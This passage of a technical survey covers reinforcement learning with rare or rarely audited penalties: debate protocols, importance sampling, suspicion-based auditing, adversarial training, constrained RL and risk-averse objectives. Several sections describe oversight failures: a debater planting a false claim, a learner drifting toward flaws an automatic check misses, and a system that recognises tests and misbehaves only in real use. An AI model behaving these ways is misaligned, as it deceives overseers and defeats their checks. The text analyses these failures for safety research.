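The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) requires something close to reading everything. It guarantees that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, but the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people can check. The newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, saves work mainly when a conclusion has independent support and can survive some errors. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes writes that she doesn't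 think the new protocol solves the examples in the 2020 post. Irving agrees that more experiments are needed. Guan and Hou report in *When Debate Fails* (2026) that the protocol did not produce truthful reasoning in its first reinforcement-learning test, which used small models.

The protocol also assumes that the estimator knows whatever the prover knows. If the prover deliberately plants a false claim in turn 13 and the estimator doesn't know where it is, the prover can pick any other turn, call the 95% estimate too low, and gain 0.05 every time. Irving proposes using the same or similar models for both roles and letting the estimator see the prover's context or reasoning.

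## Making rare events more frequent in training

Finding the flawed step makes better use of each penalty, but the trainer still has to wait for penalties to occur. A trainer who controls a simulator or an audit schedule can make penalties more frequent and then correct for this, so that the learner's incentives stay the same.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average under one set of probabilities from samples drawn under another. Let p(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, p′(x) the probability with which the trainer samples it, and f(x) the quantity to average, such as a reward. From n samples, the estimate is

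(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / p′(xᵢ).

The ratio p/p′ is the sample's importance weight. If the trainer samples an outcome 500 times as often as it naturally occurs, each occurrence counts for 1/500 as much, so the estimate is correct on average.

Sampling an event with probability p′ instead of its true probability p changes the relative variance of a one-sample estimate of p from 1/p − 1 to 1/p′ − 1. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-in-a-billion failure, whose probability takes about 100 billion plain samples to estimate to within 10%. A sampler that produced the failure half of the time, with the right mix of causes, would need about 100 samples.

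Suppose a simulator penalises half of the violations in the one-choice example instead of one in 1,000. Each penalised violation then has a weight of 1/500, and each unpenalised one a weight of about 2. The weighted rewards are −2.0 and +0.4, which still average −0.8, but the relative variance of the gradient falls from about 3,100 to 5.5. The weighted penalty also fits within the limits of 5 and 10 that standard PPO code puts on rewards, if the trainer applies the weight before clipping.

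This remedies a small q. If v is also small, the trainer has to make violations more common too, for instance by sampling actions from a less careful policy and weighting them by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. If v is 0.005 and q is 1/1000, having violations in half of the training episodes lowers the relative variance from about 312,000 to about 3,100.

### When the sampler is wrong

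In theory, the best sampler produces only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities, and its estimate has zero variance. Building it would require knowing every failure and the total probability of failure, which is the number the trainer wants to estimate. Practical samplers therefore only approximate it, and a poor approximation can give worse estimates than ordinary sampling.

Suppose that a car hits another car once in 2,000 drives and a pedestrian once in 2,000 drives. If the sampler stages car collisions in half of its drives and never stages pedestrian collisions, the estimate converges to half of the true risk, and no one can detect the error from the data. If it stages a pedestrian collision once in a million drives, the estimate is correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is too low and a few are far too high. The relative variance is about 250,000, compared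 with 999 for plain sampling.

A defensive mixture limits the weights by drawing some of the samples from the true distribution. If half of the drives come from each source, no weight can exceed 2, and the relative variance in this example is about 1,000. Corso and colleagues also combine several learned samplers, because a single sampler may concentrate on the most likely failure or the first one it finds.

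Long episodes cause a different problem. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps, so its variance can grow quickly with the episode's length. Suppose each step involves a fair coin and the sampler tilts it to 60:40. The weight averages 1, but its variance is 0.04 after one step, 1.3 after 20 steps and about 3,500 after 200. If the coins don't affect the disaster, all of this variance is added noise. Liu and Feng report that such variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient for complex traffic, and that many existing tests therefore cover only short scenes with few moving objects.

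### Samplers that adapt

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) presents an algorithm that adjusts the sampling rate of rare events while the simulation runs. For each state, the algorithm keeps separate running estimates of how much rare events and everything else contribute to expected reward. It sets the new sampling rate to the rare events' share of the total, ignoring signs. After a violation in the one-choice example, penalties contribute −1 and the gain contributes 0.2, so the simulator would penalise 83% of violations. The relative variance would be about 3.5.

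On random chains of states with a one-in-1,000 event, the algorithm estimated values more accurately than ordinary TD learning, even though TD learning got 2,300 steps of experience for each of the algorithm's. In a second test, the algorithm evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once in 1,460 days. It raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days, and its estimates converged quickly, while the TD estimates stayed noisy for much longer.

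Frank and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the true probability of the event and that the learner's actions do not affect it. A market crash may meet these conditions, and a random audit of a past violation does, but the violation itself does not. Their algorithm also only evaluates a fixed policy. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use the same idea to learn a policy that decides where to keep backup copies of a mobile user's service in case a server fails. They train the policy in a simulator with extra failures, use weights to correct for them, and then run the policy with failures at their natural rate. They prove that a version based on Q-learning converges to the best policy.

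If the learner's actions do affect the risk, the sampler can respond to them. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an adversary that learns at each step how to steer the agent towards failure. In a small grid with moving lava, where the agent failed about four times in 1,000, the method's estimates converged after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. That is about 35 times fewer episodes, but only about nine times fewer time steps, because the adversary's episodes were longer.

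### Cutting out the uneventful parts

Dense reinforcement learning removes the steps that carry no information about the disaster. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* to train the simulated traffic around a self-driving car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, the training data leave out long stretches of ordinary driving and keep dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. Feng and colleagues report that the resulting traffic made safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic.

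In a follow-up, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), each training run begins in a randomly chosen critical state, meaning one with an estimated crash risk above zero. The trainer deletes the uncritical states, joins the critical ones, and passes the reward for a crash back along the shortened chain.

Shortening the chain also helps with credit assignment. If only ten of the 200 steps between a violation and its penalty are critical, the share of the expected penalty that reaches the violation rises from 0.13 to 0.90, given a correct critic and the same settings as before. But if an error in the risk estimates makes a state look harmless, the trainer deletes that state, along with any evidence about disasters that pass through it.

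### Auditing on suspicion

An overseer who audits real transcripts can choose which ones to audit but can't stage penalties. Suppose a quick automatic check flags 2% of episodes, and these include 80% of the flawed ones. The overseer audits flagged episodes with probability 1/50 and the rest with probability 1/2000. Audits then cover 0.02/50 + 0.98/2000 = 0.00089 of all episodes, just under one in 1,000.

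To keep the expected penalty for a flaw at 1, the trainer sets the penalty to 1/a, where a is the audit probability. A flaw caught in an audit therefore receives a penalty of 50 in a flagged episode and 2,000 in an unflagged one. The average squared penalty for a flaw is a × (1/a)² = 1/a. Averaged over flawed episodes, this variance factor is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 2,000 = 440, compared with 1,000 for uniform audits.

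These rates could be improved. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) proves that when a tester can choose the starting condition but not the outcome, the best probability of sampling a condition is proportional to its true probability times the square root of its chance of failure. A flagged episode is 196 times as likely to be flawed as an unflagged one, so the overseer should be only 14 times (the square root of 196) as likely to audit it.

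| Flagged episodes | Other episodes | Share of all episodes audited | Variance factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,124 | 440 |
| 1 in 90 | 1 in 1,260 | 1 in 1,000 | 324 |
| All | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 49 | 401 |

Unflagged flaws cause most of the remaining noise. They contribute 400 to the factor of 440, so auditing every flagged episode barely helps. For a learner that violates in 2% of episodes, the relative variance of the gradient falls from about 78,000 with uniform audits to 34,000 with a factor of 440 and 25,000 with a factor of 324. This reduction is worthwhile but small compared with what a simulator allows.

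The scheme can backfire if the check gets worse. If the learner's flaws change so that the check flags only 10% of them, the factor at the original rates rises to 1,805. Dividing by the audit probability at least keeps the expected penalty at 1 whether or not the check flags the episode, so the learner has no incentive to find flaws the check misses. With a fixed penalty of 1,000, a flaw would cost 20 on average in a flagged episode and 0.5 in an unflagged one, so training would favour flaws the check misses. Reward clipping has the same effect. If the trainer clips rewards at −10, the expected loss is about 0.2 for a flagged flaw and 0.005 for an unflagged one, so an unflagged flaw becomes profitable.

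### Searching for failures

A trainer can also look for situations in which the learner fails and train on those. Learning with catastrophes, a theoretical model, assumes an overseer who can judge any transcript during training, including invented ones, but is too slow to check actions in deployment. Before each real episode, the trainer searches all possible environments for one in which the learner would cause a catastrophe. If the search succeeds, the trainer adds that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again. A competent learner stops causing catastrophes after a limited number of corrections. The penalty can be as small as −1 because the search supplies as many examples as the learner needs. An exhaustive search is far too slow in practice, so an adversary has to look for the catastrophes instead, and the guarantee then depends on how well the adversary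 can find them.

Work on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, shows that a rough idea of the danger can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a catastrophe carries a penalty of 1/τ, where τ is tiny. A standard bound on the number of trials grows with 1/τ², and even testing a single option takes about 1/τ trials. If the learner has a guess about which situations are dangerous, and the guess never underrates one by more than a factor of a, it can draw test situations from the guess and cap the penalty at slightly more than a times the largest ordinary reward. The number of trials then no longer depends on τ. With a = 10 and ordinary rewards of at most 1, a penalty of about 11 can replace one of a million. The proof requires one option that is completely safe and a guess that holds for every option, which would be hard to guarantee in practice.

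A later version drops the separate training phase. An adversary chooses the situations, and at each step the learner decides whether to test an option harmlessly or use it for real. Over T steps, the number of tests and the shortfall in reward both grow as T^(5/6), again independently of τ. At a million steps, ignoring constants, each is about a tenth of T. In this version, the learner needs estimates of how often to test each option. These estimates must never be too low, and their total must not be far too high.

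Uesato and colleagues used weaker versions of the same agent to predict which starting conditions would make it fail. An agent fails often early in training, so a network can learn from those failures which conditions are dangerous. The tester then draws many starting conditions and runs the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. In a driving simulator, this method found a crash after a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, the figures were 33 and 110,000. A random test of 300,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's training took, would still have had about a 6% chance of finding no failure.

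Estimating how often an agent fails was harder than finding one failure, because the sampler had to cover every kind of failure. The method needed 14 times fewer episodes than random testing in the driving task, and 34 times fewer with the humanoid, to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't work if the finished agent fails in ways that look nothing like the earlier failures.

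### Adversarial training on text

Adversarial training adds the failures that a search finds to the training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried it on a language task with an artificial catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

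- Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier rated as safe.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score.

After the training, contractors took about twice as long to find new failures. They needed 26 minutes on average to fool the final classifier with the tool, up from 13 for the original, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The failures they found also seemed less blatant, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

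Ordinary testing could not have detected this improvement. On 100,033 fresh passages, of which 2,447 were injurious, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Both already used thresholds strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless passages, but this hardly affected the quality of the filtered stories. Ziegler and colleagues leave open whether such strict thresholds would affect quality as little on open-ended tasks.

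The result is encouraging but limited. Adversarial training did not eliminate failures, and the researchers found failures more blatant than those the contractors had found. An attempt to train a language model as the attacker failed. The researchers also measured success by resistance to attacks similar to those used in training, which provides little evidence about failures that none of the attackers thought of.

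More recent work on driving trains the adversary and the driver together. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, give the adversary a limited budget of disturbances, so it must learn which few moments are dangerous enough to exploit. The adversary aims only to cause failures such as collisions. The driver balances safety against efficiency, which guards against a policy that avoids every collision by barely moving.

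### Failures that a search can't find

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that adversarial training may miss failures that are extremely rare or that the system hides. Even billions of attempts may not turn up a one-in-a-trillion failure, and users may later search harder than the developers did. An AI system that recognises tests could behave well in all of them and cause harm only in real use. The method of Uesato and colleagues would share this weakness, since earlier versions of such a system might also hide the behaviour.

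The proposed alternative is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the network, without finding an input that causes one. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each is active on one input in 100 and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. A more general method approximates the network's activity with a bell-curve distribution and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's mean and covariance, then uses the result at the output to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The trainer could then reduce that probability directly. In the one-choice example, this would be like knowing that the expected penalty is 1 without ever sampling a penalty.

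The independence assumption is the weak point when misbehaviour is deliberate. If a decision to cause harm switches on all 20 features together, and the system makes that decision on one input in a million, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶ and the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ is far too low. The Alignment Research Center argues that an imprecise estimate can still expose a deceptive system, because such a system would be much more likely than a benign one to act catastrophically. This argument holds only if the method detects the features' shared cause.

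When the Alignment Research Center published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. They tend to model a network's typical behaviour well and its rare behaviour badly, because fit is measured as an average over inputs. They also need an automatic detector with a reasonable chance of recognising any catastrophe, and the researchers did not yet know how to build one.

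## Constrained learning when violations are seldom observed

Even with many examples of bad events, a designer has to choose the size of the penalty M. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on harm, such as one violation in 1,000 episodes, and the training procedure searches for a penalty that keeps violations within that limit.

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary learning task with a second signal, the cost, alongside the reward. Write J(π) for the average reward of a policy π and C(π) for its average cost per episode. The learner must

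maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. If a violation costs 1 and everything else costs 0, then C(π) is the probability of a violation. The usual way to solve the problem is through its Lagrangian,

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a price on cost. Training alternates between two updates:

- The policy takes a gradient step that raises the Lagrangian at the current λ. For this step, λ works exactly like a penalty per unit of cost.
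- The multiplier changes to max(0, λ + k_I(c − d)), where c is the average cost in the latest batch and k_I is a step size. It rises when the batch exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) point out in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that training with a fixed penalty weight is the special case in which λ never changes. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) argue in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* that limits are also easier to choose than weights. A designer may know how fast a robot must walk, but not how many units of reward a unit of energy is worth.

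If the overseer observes every violation by the learner with one choice, a violation is worth 0.2 − λ, so the correct multiplier is 0.2. If audits catch only one violation in 1,000, a learner that always violates is caught in only one episode in 1,000. A limit of 1/1000 on caught violations would therefore permit everything, and λ would fall to zero. Holding actual violations to one in 1,000 requires a limit of one in a million on caught violations. λ must then reach g/q = 200, and the learner still gains by violating until it does. With k_I = 1, a learner that always violates raises λ by only about 0.001 per batch, so λ takes about 200,000 batches to reach 200.

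The multiplier then passes through the same stages as a penalty set by hand. If the trainer subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and clips the result at −10, raising λ above about 10 has no further effect. Violations continue to exceed the limit, so λ rises indefinitely. GRPO's normalisation cancels a large λ just as it cancels a large M. The designer can at least tell from the rising λ that a later stage is removing the penalty, which would not be visible with a fixed M.

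Bohez and colleagues observe that a large multiplier can also destabilise training. They in effect divide both the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ. At λ = 200, the gain from a violation shrinks to 0.001 and a caught violation counts for about −1. This scaling bounds both terms without changing their ratio, so it preserves the incentive that reward clipping would destroy.

### What a batch shows about a rare cost

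In the easier case, the overseer observes every violation. With a limit of d = 1/1000 and batches of 256 episodes, a policy exactly at the limit has a 77% chance (0.999^256) of producing a batch with no violations, and the multiplier λ falls after every such batch. A batch with one violation has an average cost of 1/256, about four times the limit, and raises λ by roughly three times as much as a clean batch lowers it.

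These movements cancel on average, but a single batch gives very little information about the policy. The standard deviation of a batch's average cost is 0.002, twice the limit. If the policy violated the constraint at twice the permitted rate, 60% of batches would contain no violation. With rare audits and a limit of one in a million on caught violations, 99.97% of batches would contain no caught violation, and a batch with one would give an estimated rate 3,900 times the limit.

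The multiplier also reacts late. It adds up past excesses over the limit, so it keeps rising until violations fall back to the limit. By then it is at its highest, and it pushes violations well below the limit before it comes down. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this as integral control, which is prone to oscillation. In the paper's example, the cost and the multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart.

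Better measurements alone would not stop the oscillation. Even with exact costs and gradients, the one-choice learner settles into a permanent cycle when the multiplier step size k_I is one hundredth of η. λ swings between 0 and 0.4, while the probability of a violation swings between about a fifth of the limit and 18 times the limit. The violation probability averaged over a cycle equals the limit. One cycle takes over 70,000 updates even at η = 1, and the cycle length grows roughly in proportion to 1/d.

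A multiplier that changes as fast as the policy would keep the later swings within about 25% of the limit, but convergence proofs for the method have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that with a slower multiplier, training goes through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

### Averaging, PID control and trust regions

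The simplest way to reduce the noise is to average the cost over more episodes. Averaging over 400 batches, or about 100,000 episodes, reduces the standard error to a tenth of the limit. But the average then reflects the policy from about 200 batches earlier, which adds delay to a system that already reacts late.

Stooke and colleagues address the delay with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard technique for thermostats and industrial machinery. Write e for the excess c − d. The multiplier becomes

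λ = max(0, k_P e + k_I Σe + k_D × (latest change in cost)).

The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term raises λ while cost is climbing, possibly before the cost reaches the limit. Their analysis shows that the ordinary method's damping comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In the one-choice example, these two contributions cancel exactly at the correct multiplier, so the cycle never dies out. The proportional term adds further damping.

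They report the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Their example of damped oscillations has a cost limit of 200, so cost is plentiful. The oscillation is harder to damp when cost is rare. With k_I at a hundredth of η, the one-choice learner needs a k_P of about 2 to remove the oscillation at a limit of one in ten, and sampling noise then typically moves the multiplier λ by 0.04. At a limit of one in 1,000, it needs a k_P of about 200. λ is then zero after a batch with no violations and about 0.8 after a batch with one, so a rapid, random oscillation replaces the slow one.

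The benefit of PID control may be small even when costs are frequent. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with an ordinary multiplier and 19.9 with no constraint.

A cost critic can provide a signal in batches without violations if it recognises situations that often lead to them. It works for the chain of mishaps described earlier, but it has the same difficulty with a random audit as a reward critic does.

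Constrained policy optimization (CPO) solves a small optimisation problem at each update instead of using a slowly changing multiplier. As Tangri and Calliess (2026) describe it in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, CPO considers policies within a KL divergence δ of the current one and, among those whose estimated cost meets the limit, looks for the one with the highest estimated reward. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

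CPO comes with a guarantee that the next policy's average cost exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) γ/(1 − γ)² × (largest average cost advantage in any state).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee multiplies the advantage term by 1,400, so it is useless for a cost that never exceeds 1 per episode unless the advantages are tiny. It also leaves out estimation error, which is the main problem here. The estimated cost is zero in the 77% of batches without a violation, and without a helpful critic the update then optimizes only reward.

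### Denser costs and cost-aware states

Setting a stricter limit does not reliably eliminate violations. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on Safety Gym. With a limit of zero, both still violated the constraint after convergence. A limit of −1 eliminated CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward. Negative limits made no difference to the Lagrangian method.

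He and colleagues blamed costs that appear only when a violation occurs. They tried adding a cost for every step that brought the agent closer to a hazard. CPO then quickly reached zero violations, again with lower reward, while the Lagrangian method came close to zero with satisfactory reward. To avoid designing such costs by hand, they searched for one automatically. They trained agents with 50 candidate cost functions, kept the five that led to the fewest violations, altered those at random and repeated the process. They report zero violations in every test environment, with reward comparable to that of the baselines. However, the search has to measure each candidate's violation rate, which requires a lot of data when violations are rare. Gelo and colleagues redistributed a final cost over earlier steps, which also makes the cost denser, but their method too needs enough violations to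 learn from.

Another approach adds the cost so far to what the learner observes. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, do this and subtract λ times an episode's total cost whenever that total exceeds a budget. The learner can then become more careful as it approaches the budget. They prove that at most a share α of episodes will exceed the budget under the best policy if

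λ ≥ (best reward without constraints − best reward with no episode over budget) / (α × budget).

This value is safe but not the smallest that would work. For the one-choice learner with a budget of 0.5 and α = 1/1000, the formula gives 400, whereas any λ above 0.2 deters a violation that the overseer always observes. Using the formula therefore reintroduces the very large penalty.

In practice, the value-learning version starts with a chosen λ and cuts it by 5% whenever no recent episode has exceeded the budget, down to a floor. This suits frequent violations. But if violations occur once in 1,000 episodes and each check covers ten new episodes, λ would be cut about a hundred times between violations. That would reduce it to 0.6% of its earlier value, or to the floor if that is higher, and a violation only pauses the cuts without raising λ.

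State augmentation can work very well when cost builds up visibly. On the simulated car task, the method in *Saute RL* reduced the average cost from 19.9 to 0.22, while its task score was 2.81, compared with 2.96 without a constraint. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost. When violations are found only by random audit, the learner can't see cost building up before it is penalized.

### The Cantelli bound

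The average cost can also be the wrong thing to limit. A self-driving car's owner cares less about average battery use than about the chance of running out. Tangri and Calliess study constraints of this kind, in which the total cost X of an episode may exceed a limit ℓ in at most a share α of episodes. They compare three ways to estimate such a constraint from N episodes:

| Estimate | Episodes that contribute | Order of relative variance |
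|---|---|---|
| Indicator: count the episodes over the limit | pN, where p is the violation probability | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR: average the worst share α of episodes | αN | 1/(αN) |
| Cantelli: use the mean and variance of cost | fN, where f is the share of episodes with any cost | 1/(fN) |

This is the same 1/p effect as for a rare penalty, with the share of contributing episodes in place of p. As the permitted share α shrinks, fewer episodes contribute to the indicator and CVaR estimates, but every episode with some cost still contributes to the Cantelli estimate. With p and α at 1/1000, f = 1 and N = 256, the relative variance is on the order of 4 for the indicator and CVaR estimates and 0.004 for the Cantelli estimate. These results assume, among other things, that the contributing episodes do not themselves become highly variable and that the trainer does not use a critic.

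Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of a large value using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ. For t > 0,

P(X ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Setting t = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives the constraint

(1/α − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², together with μ ≤ ℓ.

The limit must therefore be at least seven standard deviations above the mean cost for α = 2%, and almost 32 for α = 0.1%. This requirement is very cautious because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

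Tangri and Calliess added the constraint to CPO and called the result Canary. They tested it with α = 2% in three environments: EcoAnt, a four-legged robot with a limited battery; PointGoal, a robot crossing an area with hazards; and IcyLake, a walk across a frozen lake with icy tiles. Each entry below gives the share of episodes over the cost limit, the share of 30 training runs that met the 2% target, and the average reward, all for the second half of training.

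| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 69%, 0%, 1,321 | 51%, 0%, 69 | 31%, 0%, 1.00 |
| CPO with indicator | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| PPO with CVaR | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35%, 0%, 1.00 |
| CPO with CVaR | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |

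Canary was the most reliable method overall, although CPO with CVaR matched it on PointGoal, and about one in eight of Canary's runs missed the target on two of the tasks. This reliability came with considerably lower reward. On EcoAnt, Canary earned 40% of the reward of CPO with an indicator, though the latter exceeded the target by half. On IcyLake, Canary earned a reward of 0.67, when 0.93 was possible with violations averaging 2.0%.

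Some of Canary's safety came from how conservative Cantelli's inequality is, rather than from low noise. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, no run satisfied the Cantelli constraint, yet most had violations in well under 2% of episodes. A less conservative formula would still have been dangerous. On EcoAnt, assuming a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about two million.

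The advantage disappears when the cost is sparse, as it is with rare audits. If an episode costs 1 for a caught violation and 0 otherwise, f equals p, and the Cantelli estimate is as noisy as counting. It can also be stricter for no benefit: with ℓ = 0.5 and α = 1/1000, it requires violations to stay below one in 4,000. The method needs a cost that varies among ordinary episodes, such as energy use or distance from a hazard. A suspicion score for every transcript would also provide a dense cost, but the constraint would then apply to the score and would control dishonesty only as well as the score measures it.

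### Lagrangian training of language models

Language-model developers already use dense scores of this kind. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and compared pairs of answers separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. One network learned a helpfulness reward from these judgements, and another learned a cost that was positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. PPO then trained the language model Alpaca-7B on the reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rose whenever the average cost was too high.

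Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning could not easily enforce this, so they limited the average cost instead. A model can meet that limit and still occasionally give harmful answers. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of +10, the average is −0.89. They included an adjustable safety margin that lowers the permitted average, but many harmless answers can still offset a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each answer separately, as a cost of at most zero.

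Harmful answers were frequent in this training. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, and their first prompts came mainly from safety datasets. The model learned to handle most of these prompts safely, so from the second of three rounds, researchers attacked it by hand and added the kinds of prompt that still produced harm. In effect, they kept raising v as training lowered it. *BeaverTails* (2023), which reported that Lagrangian training lowered Alpaca-7B's cost scores, also used prompts designed to provoke harm. These results show that a multiplier can balance helpfulness against frequent, recognisable harm, but they provide little evidence about a violation that occurs once in 1,000 answers or that the cost model usually misses.

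*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, includes several of the stabilisers described above. It estimates cost with a moving average, divides the training losses by 1 + λ and keeps PPO's clip. Its multiplier follows

ln λ ← ln λ + k λ × (excess cost), with step size k.

This keeps λ positive, but λ recovers slowly after shrinking during a period with few observed violations. For the same excess cost, λ takes about 100 times as long to double from 0.01 as from 1.

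Other recent methods change the constraint or how it is enforced. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. It also describes SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

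*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and seeks a guarantee that holds with high probability. When violations are rare, a guarantee based on counting them requires many test answers. Showing with 95% confidence that a model violates less than once in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000 independent test answers without a violation. If audits catch only one in every 1,000 violations, it takes about three million answers without a detected violation.

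## Risk-averse objectives

A risk-averse objective gives bad outcomes more weight, whereas a constraint limits how often they may occur. To a learner that maximises average reward, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 1, but under a risk-averse objective it can be hundreds of times worse. A smaller penalty may then be enough to deter the learner from an act, if the trainer can estimate the objective from the available episodes.

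### Valuing one gamble

Let R be the total reward of an episode, J its mean and V its variance. Variance criteria penalise spread, for example by maximising J − cV or J − c√V for some weight c. The entropic criterion is

−(1/φ) ln E[exp(−φR)],

where a larger risk parameter φ means more aversion to risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which appeared above as a constraint, is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of episodes.

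Consider a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001. Its variance is 999 and its standard deviation about 31.6.

| Criterion | Setting | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | −1 |
| Mean minus c × variance | c = 0.01 | −11 |
| Mean minus c × standard deviation | c = 1 | −33 |
| Entropic | φ = 0.001 | −1.7 |
| Entropic | φ = 0.01 | −314 |
| Entropic | φ = 0.1 | −931 |
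| CVaR | α = 0.01 | −100 |
| CVaR | α = 0.001 | −1,000 |

Variance measures the danger of this gamble badly. A coin flip between −32.6 and +30.6 has the same mean and variance, so every variance criterion rates the two gambles equally, though one can lose 1,000 and the other cannot lose 33. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, cite earlier evidence that mean-variance measures underestimate rare catastrophes. Variance is also hard to optimise. As Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, explain, maximising average reward under a variance limit is computationally intractable in general, even when the environment is fully known. They settle for local improvement by policy gradient, using

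∇V = E[R² ∇log p(τ)] − 2J∇J.

The first term squares the penalty. In the one-choice example, a single penalised episode contributes about 500,000 to the estimate.

The entropic criterion responds strongly to rare disasters, but its coefficient φ is hard to choose. Tamar and colleagues call the coefficient non-intuitive, and in the table, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the same gamble 180 times worse.

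The CVaR parameter is easier to interpret. The worst 1% of outcomes consists of the 0.1% that lose 1,000 and another 0.9% that lose nothing, which average −100. However, that figure is just the mean multiplied by 100. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give the general rule. If x is the best possible return and outcomes below x are rarer than α, then

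CVaR = (mean − (1 − α)x)/α.

Among gambles that meet this condition and share the same best outcome, a CVaR learner makes the same choices as one that maximises the mean. Suppose a second gamble loses 300 with probability 0.005 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.01, its CVaR is −150, worse than the first gamble's −100, and its mean is also worse (−1.5 against −1). At α = 0.001, the second gamble has the better CVaR, −300 against −1,000. A CVaR learner is therefore more cautious about severity than a mean-maximising one only when α is small enough for failures to fill much of the tail, and estimating CVaR at a small α takes many episodes.

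### Whole episodes or single steps

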